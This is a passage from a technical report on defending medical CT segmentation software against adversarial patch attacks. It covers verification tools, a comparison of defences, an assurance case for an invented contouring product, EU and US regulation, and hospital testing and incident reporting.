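Formal verification tries to calculate every output that a model could produce from a given range of inputs. If no possible output gives a pixel the wrong label, that pixel is safe within that range. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present one of the broadest tools for this, and state that large segmentation models cannot be verified exactly. The tool accepts 3D inputs, but they tested this on a model that classifies four-frame video clips of handwritten digits. It verified seven of ten clips against pixel-value changes of up to 3 out of 255, and the other three results were inconclusive. The tool does not yet support attention layers.

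The same tool has a probabilistic method for segmentation. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it on a U-Net with 14.8 million parameters that outlines the lungs in X-rays 512 pixels wide. They ran the network on thousands of randomly altered copies of an image and calculated bounds on the network's scores at every pixel. With 99.7% confidence, the scores stay within those bounds for at least 99.9% of further random alterations of the same kind. The analysis took 5.6 minutes on average.

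The weakness of this method is that it assumes random alterations, whereas an attacker searches for the rare patch that works, which could easily belong to the remaining 0.1%. The method is good evidence about scanner noise and similar disturbances, for which a developer can describe the likely alterations. It does not limit how much damage the worst patch can do, however high the stated percentages are.

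### Comparing the options

The table compares the main defences.

| Defence | What it promises | Accuracy on clean images | Extra time | Evidence on medical segmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | Resistance to attacks like those in training | Small to moderate loss | Several times longer training; none in use | Tested against whole-image attacks |
| Limited attention | Less spread from a patch | Loss below 0.01 IoU | Little | None; everyday and street scenes |
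| Filtered-ViT | Less influence from several patches | Unclear | Filtering and many partial views | None; two classified images |
| Internal-feature detector | An alarm, without proof | Mask unchanged; false alarms | Little | None; street scenes |
| Checks of the mask | An alarm, without proof | Mask unchanged; false alarms | From almost none to a second model run | Indirect, from attack studies |
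| Demasked Smoothing, detection | Proof that an attack on a certified pixel causes an alert | Mask unchanged; 20% false alerts | About 20 runs in the 3D example | None found |
| Demasked Smoothing, recovery | Proof that a certified label stays the same | IoU halved | At least five runs | None found |
| Randomised smoothing | Proof against small total changes | Large loss for thin structures | About 100 runs | X-ray, skin and bowel images |
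| Probabilistic verification | Bounds for most random alterations | Mask unchanged | About 6 minutes for one X-ray | Lung X-ray |

The manufacturer of the imaginary liver product can start with the easiest improvements, which are to blank out everything outside the body, shorten the windows as far as accuracy allows, and compare each mask with the patient's previous scan. If the failures continue, the next step is adversarial training with patches. The modified form of Demasked Smoothing is worth testing on stored scans, because it is the only option here that could prove something about a distant patch's effect on a particular tumour. A manufacturer should treat it as research until someone has measured its false alerts on CT.

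After each change, the evaluator has to repeat the patch tests with an adaptive attack. For a detector, this means searching for a patch that both changes the mask and avoids the alarm. The manufacturer should report the number of failures under this attack, even if the old attack now causes fewer.

A reviewer also has to act on the alarm. Demasked Smoothing has an advantage here because the copy that disagrees shows which slab to suspect. The software could show the reviewer that slab and the segmentation mask it produced with the slab hidden.

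## Building the assurance case and meeting the law

A manufacturer that has calculated a patch's reach, run the tests and added defences still has to convince regulators and hospitals that the product is safe enough. An assurance case sets out that argument. It starts with one claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A good case also lists what would prove each claim wrong, so that a regulator or hospital knows what to look for. Neither EU nor US law requires an assurance case for patches specifically, but both call for much of the evidence that would go into one.

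### AMLAS, a published method

The University of York's AMLAS is a published method for building such cases for machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, intended it for safety-critical uses, including healthcare. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes six stages, with templates for the argument. For a remote patch, the stages would work roughly as follows:

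1. **Scope:** identify the harm to which the model could contribute, such as a wrong contour in a treatment plan.
2. **Safety requirements:** turn that harm into something testable, such as a limit on how far a patch may move an organ's edge.
3. **Data:** record where the training scans and masks came from, and who could change them.
4. **Learning:** justify the choice of network, window size and training method.
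5. **Verification:** test the finished model on separate scans, preferably with independent testers.
6. **Deployment:** check that the model still meets its requirements once it is connected to the hospital's scanners, PACS and staff.

AMLAS has no protocol for patches, so the manufacturer has to supply one. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) also refers to IEC TR 80001-2-9, a technical report on security assurance cases for medical devices on hospital networks. But the IEC report covers general security capabilities such as user authentication. Nobody appears to have published an assurance case for medical segmentation software under patch attack, so the example below is invented.

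### A case for an invented contouring product

Suppose a product outlines the stomach, duodenum, kidneys and spinal cord on planning CTs of patients with liver tumours. It processes windows of 128 by 128 by 128 voxels at 1.5 mm spacing, and a radiation oncologist reviews every contour. The most worrying error is a contour that omits the part of the duodenum beside the tumour. The planning software might then allow too high a dose there, which could cause bleeding or a perforation.

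The manufacturer's top claim is that a remote patch cannot cause an unreviewed, harmful contour. Three of those words need defining first.

The claim that a patch cannot change distant labels is stronger than any test can support, and the FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure. The manufacturer should therefore state the limits of its claim, for example that it covers one software version and patches up to 50 mm wide that are at least 50 mm from the organ.

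"Harmful" could mean that the contour's edge is more than 5 mm inside the real organ's edge anywhere within 20 mm of the treatment target, or that the dose to the real organ exceeds its limit when staff recalculate the plan with a correct contour.

The word "unreviewed" leaves a loophole, because if a doctor looks at a wrong contour and approves it, the claim is still true as worded but the patient is no safer. A contour should count as reviewed only if someone compared it with the scan under conditions in which tests have shown that staff find this kind of error.

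Five smaller claims support the top one.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What is usually missing | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access: nobody can add a patch to a scan without the software or staff noticing | Signature checks on every scan, supervised scanner rooms, records of training data | Scanners that sign images | The software accepts an altered or unsigned scan |
| Reach: a patch beyond a stated distance cannot change the contour | A calculation from the configuration files, and a test with a patch beyond the limit | Details of normalisation, cropping and post-processing | A patch beyond the limit changes the contour |
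| Tested success: patches within reach rarely cause a harmful contour | White-box attacks on scans from several hundred patients, with shuffled patches as controls | Any such test | A stronger attack succeeds more often |
| Detection: the software flags contours that a patch has changed | Attacks designed to avoid the alarm, and the false-alarm rate on clean scans | Attacks designed to avoid the alarm | A patch changes the contour without an alarm, or staff dismiss most alarms |
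| Review: staff correct the harmful contours that remain | Planted errors in the hospital's normal workflow | Detection rates for small errors near the tumour | Staff approve the planted errors |

FDA's example of a sound assumption is that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay its traffic. To support the access claim, the product therefore has to check each scan itself rather than rely on the hospital's firewall. If it accepts unsigned scans because the hospital's scanner cannot sign them, the access claim is weak and the assurance case has to rely more on the other four claims. A signature check also does not protect against objects in the scanner's field of view or compromised scanners, which need the separate controls described earlier.

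The reach claim holds for any pattern in the patch if the calculation includes every step of the software. For this product, the limit is 190.5 mm along each axis, plus a few voxels for resampling. A patch in the first few slices therefore cannot change the duodenum's label if the duodenum begins 250 mm further down the body, though a patch in the dark margin level with the duodenum still might. In an abdominal scan, the reach claim will usually reduce the number of places to test but not remove the need for testing.

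Claims about how often the attack succeeds in tests are the hardest to support today, because nobody has published a test of patches that change distant labels in medical software. A manufacturer that cites only results from street scenes, or from attacks that add faint noise to the whole scan, should record this as a gap in its assurance case.

### Combining the claims

A patch harms the patient only if it gets past every barrier, so it is tempting to multiply the failure rates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that white-box patches cause a harmful contour in 9 of 300 patients and that the automatic checks miss 4 of those 9. The 95% upper bound for 4 failures in 300 patients is 3.0%. What review adds depends on how many of the remaining errors staff catch:

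- staff catch 90%: 3.0% × 0.1 = 0.3%
- staff catch half: 3.0% × 0.5 = 1.5%
- nobody reviews the contours: 3.0%

The 90% figure would be a mistake if it came from a test with large, obvious errors, because automatic checks remove many of these before review, such as an organ in two pieces. The errors that remain may be small shifts of an edge, which are hard for people to detect too, as the bladder study by Guberina and colleagues showed. The manufacturer should therefore measure review on the contours that passed the checks, so that the same easy errors don't count towards both the detection and review claims.

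These percentages assume that someone has already put a patch in the scan. The manufacturer can't sensibly multiply them by the chance of an attack, because FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. FDA instead asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a weakness.

### If nobody reviews the contours

Some hospitals may want to save time by sending contours straight to the planning system without review. The assurance case can then no longer include the review claim, and its top claim has to become that a remote patch cannot cause a harmful contour at all.

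An alarm can be a coloured warning beside the contour when someone reviews it, but without a reviewer, any alarm or failure of the alarm has to keep the contour out of the planning system until a person has looked at it. False alarms also matter more without a reviewer. If the detector flags 5% of clean scans and the hospital plans 2,000 treatments a year, staff will have to examine about 100 clean scans, which may be acceptable. Yatsura and colleagues measured a false-alert rate of 20% on pixels of everyday photographs. At that rate, a few flagged voxels in almost every scan could stop the whole service.

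The manufacturer could instead limit automatic transfer to organs far from the treatment target and keep review for the rest. Mody and colleagues' results suggest that most contour errors in those distant organs have little effect on dose. Whoever makes the change should also check the product's authorisation, because the two contouring products described at the start of the report have US clearances that require a clinician's review. A hospital that skipped the review would be using them outside their cleared use.

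### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) already applies to contouring software. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, and their risk management must include information security. They must also specify the IT security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. The regulation does not mention adversarial examples, but a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a well-known type of attack lies outside the state of the art.

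Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components or inputs designed to make the model err. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the act with the latest changes and shows none to Article 15. "Where appropriate" gives manufacturers room for judgement, and an assurance case is a good place to justify that judgement.

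These duties do not yet bind medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to August 2028. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, describes this as a one-year delay, which lawmakers agreed because the necessary standards, guidance and assessment bodies were not ready. The main dates for a device manufacturer are:

| Date | What is due |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on applying the AI Act together with product laws |
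| 2 August 2027 | Commission acts that specify where product laws may replace AI Act duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a template for post-market monitoring plans |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

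The Commission acts due in August 2027 may limit AI Act duties, including those in Article 15, where device law gives equal or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. Device law has no specific provision on adversarial examples, so the Commission would find it hard to justify dropping the one in Article 15.

A rule the European Union added in July 2026 treats a product as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on products with digital elements. The rule doesn't apply to contouring software, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products that the Medical Device Regulation covers.

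For patches, the assessment procedure may matter more than the wording of Article 15. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body that is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests can run its own. If other means of checking have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. With that access, it could carry out the white-box attack that an outside evaluator usually cannot. It is unclear whether notified bodies will have staff who know how to do this.

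Two exceptions leave gaps. First, a product on the market before August 2028 falls under the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, unless it is intended for public authorities. Some public hospitals may count as public authorities, so manufacturers should find out how each country treats them. Second, most components released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the rule that suppliers of AI components must agree in writing to give the manufacturer the information and technical access it needs. A manufacturer that builds on a public pretrained segmentation model has to investigate the model's training data without that help.

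The rules could change again. In December 2025, the Commission proposed amending the device regulations and moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. The July 2026 regulation moved only machinery there. Taylor Wessing therefore describes the framework for medical devices as dual. A manufacturer planning for 2028 should follow the December proposal but not rely on it.

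In England, the law comes closer to requiring an assurance case. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy health software, require a clinical safety case and a hazard log. They cover clinical risk in general, so a hospital could list a remote patch in its log as one cause of a wrong contour.

### US law and FDA guidance

In the US, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA interprets this broadly enough to include a device with only a USB port. A manufacturer that applies to sell one must:

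- submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing them
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and release updates
- provide a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device

The software list would show that a product uses nnU-Net, for example, but it doesn't have to show which scans the model was trained on, so the manufacturer needs a separate record of those scans.

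FDA's current guidance on how to meet these duties, issued in February 2026, is not binding. It recommends, among other things, a threat model, a security risk assessment, penetration tests and an analysis of attacks that could harm several patients at once. A universal patch belongs in that last analysis. A penetration test report should describe the testers' independence and expertise and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. A manufacturer could report its patch tests in the same format.

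FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) addresses AI more directly. FDA's website still marks it as a draft and not for implementation, and the final version is on the B-list of FDA's guidance agenda, behind its first priorities. The draft lists "model evasion" as an example of an AI risk and describes it as attackers crafting or modifying inputs to deceive a model into incorrect classifications. A remote patch fits that description, although the passage does not mention patches or segmentation.

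The tests the draft asks for are less well suited to patches. FDA lists two as a minimum, penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which testers feed the software malformed inputs. Fuzz testing can find a file that crashes the software, but it is very unlikely to find a working patch. In the 3D experiments by Malik and colleagues, random noise did far less damage than a deliberate attack. A penetration test would find a patch only if its scope included the model and the testers deliberately searched for patches. A manufacturer could therefore run both tests and learn nothing about remote patches.

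In practice, FDA reviewers may ask for more. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a dramatic increase in FDA's security questions about AI devices, although the law firm's examples concern data management and poisoning. It also summarises CR515, an Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) report that lists 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices, including inputs crafted to cause errors. AAMI (2026) announced in March that FDA had added CR515 to its database of recognised standards. Manufacturers can cite a recognised standard in an application but do not have to use it.

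### Standards, and the missing pass mark

Two international standards provide most of the structure for this work. ISO 14971, which covers safety risk, requires the manufacturer to trace each hazard to a possible harm, estimate the risk, reduce it and judge the remaining risk. For the invented product, the record would link a patch to a missing piece of the duodenum label, the missing piece to an excessive dose, and the dose to bleeding or perforation. A companion ISO document explains how to apply the standard to machine learning, including information security, without changing its requirements.

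IEC 81001-5-1 covers security activities throughout the life of health software, such as design, testing and vulnerability handling. The FDA names it as one framework manufacturers could use, and as a standard that may partly meet the FDA's testing recommendations.

FDA wants the safety and security assessments done separately and then connected. For example, suppose ordinary artefacts make the product's segmentation lose part of the duodenum once in 10,000 scans. A safety team might accept that, but the error's natural rarity offers no protection if an attacker can cause it at will. FDA makes this point about software faults in general, and recommends assessing each one for its security impact as well.

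Neither the EU laws nor FDA's recommendations set a numerical threshold for patch robustness. ISO 14971 and IEC 81001-5-1 don't set one either, because the first lets the manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable and the second specifies activities. The published scope of AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025) covers threats from data collection to maintenance but mentions no threshold. Anyone told that a product "meets the standard for patch robustness" should therefore ask which standard and what threshold the claim refers to.

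Without an official figure, the manufacturer has to choose its own before testing. For the invented product, a reasonable rule would be to require no harmful contours in 300 patients under the main white-box attack and to investigate any failure. Meeting that requirement would put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The investigation matters more than the percentage, because a low average gives little reassurance if the attacker can tell in advance which patients' scans are vulnerable. A manufacturer could set a looser limit for a product with effective review, but should explain why the reviewer would catch the failures that limit allows.

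### Acceptance testing in the hospital

A hospital usually can't repeat the manufacturer's attack because it has neither the model's parameters nor the staff to build patches. It can ask for the results sheet, the software version tested, the calculated reach and the reasons for the pass mark. Arnett suggests in the trade magazine *24x7* that CR515 gives hospitals another document to ask about when they buy equipment or discuss support.

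The hospital can test what the manufacturer cannot, which is its own installation and staff. On a test system separate from patient records, it could:

- run about 30 local, de-identified scans and compare the contours with those its clinicians accepted
- send a scan of a test object without a signature, and another whose file has changed since signing, and confirm that the software rejects both
- ask the manufacturer for a set of already patched scans and confirm that the alarms appear on the hospital's own screens
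- add contours with planted errors to a review exercise and record which ones staff correct

Thirty scans can reveal a wrong setting, but they are too few to be good evidence about attacks. The patched scans show only that known patches trigger an alarm in this installation.

### Checks after an update

An assurance case applies to one version of the product in one setting. Each change affects different parts of it:

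| Change | Claims to check again |
| --- | --- |
| Retrained model | Tested success, detection and review |
| New window size, voxel spacing or normalisation | Reach, tested success and detection |
| New scanner, PACS or cloud connection | Access, and a local accuracy test |
| Preview or review step switched off | The whole case |

FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the software's architecture, structure and connectivity unchanged among those generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity. It recommends less security documentation for them, though it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change. This is reasonable for encryption or passwords but a poor assumption for patches, because retraining changes the parameters that a white-box patch exploits. A manufacturer should therefore repeat the patch tests after retraining, even if no regulator asks for them.

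The tester has to train new patches for the new model. Patches often fail on a model other than the one they were built for, so testing with only the old ones could make almost any update look like an improvement. The hospital can do a simpler check by keeping its 30 local scans, running the model on them before and after each update, and having a clinician look at every contour whose edge has moved by more than a few millimetres.

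### Monitoring and incident reports

FDA's draft recommends that manufacturers monitor AI devices after sale for changes in performance, patients and input data, including corrupted data. A manufacturer could track how often staff make large edits to a contour, separately for each scanner and software version. This would help to reveal a faulty update or an attack on every scan, but it would probably miss an attack on a few patients. Suppose that a hospital contours 2,000 scans a year and staff normally make large edits to 5% of them:

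- expected number of large edits: 2,000 × 0.05 = 100
- normal variation (one standard deviation): √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 10

Five attacked scans would raise the total to 105 at most, well within the normal variation. So the hospital also needs triggers for single cases, such as a failed signature check, a large part of an organ left unlabelled in a good-quality scan, or a contour that changes completely when staff crop the scan and run it again.

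When staff suspect an attack, they should save the scan exactly as the software received it, the unedited contour, the software version and the logs. Many systems keep only the corrected contour, and without the unedited one nobody can tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. The hospital should then plan treatment from a manually drawn contour and check other patients whose scans came by the same route.

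Staff may have to report an error even if they caught it before treatment. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a serious incident includes a malfunction that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. The manufacturer must report it within 15 days of learning of it, shortened to 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The AI Act also requires incident reports, but for medical devices these cover only breaches of fundamental rights, so a wrong contour would normally be reported under the Medical Device Regulation.

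US manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Section 524B also requires the manufacturer to fix the weakness. If the weakness could cause uncontrolled risk, the manufacturer must release an update as soon as possible, outside its normal schedule. Fixing a weakness to remote adversarial patches might mean retraining the model, which takes much longer than correcting a line of code. The manufacturer's plan should therefore include a temporary measure it can apply the same day, such as rejecting unsigned scans or switching off automatic contours for the affected organ.
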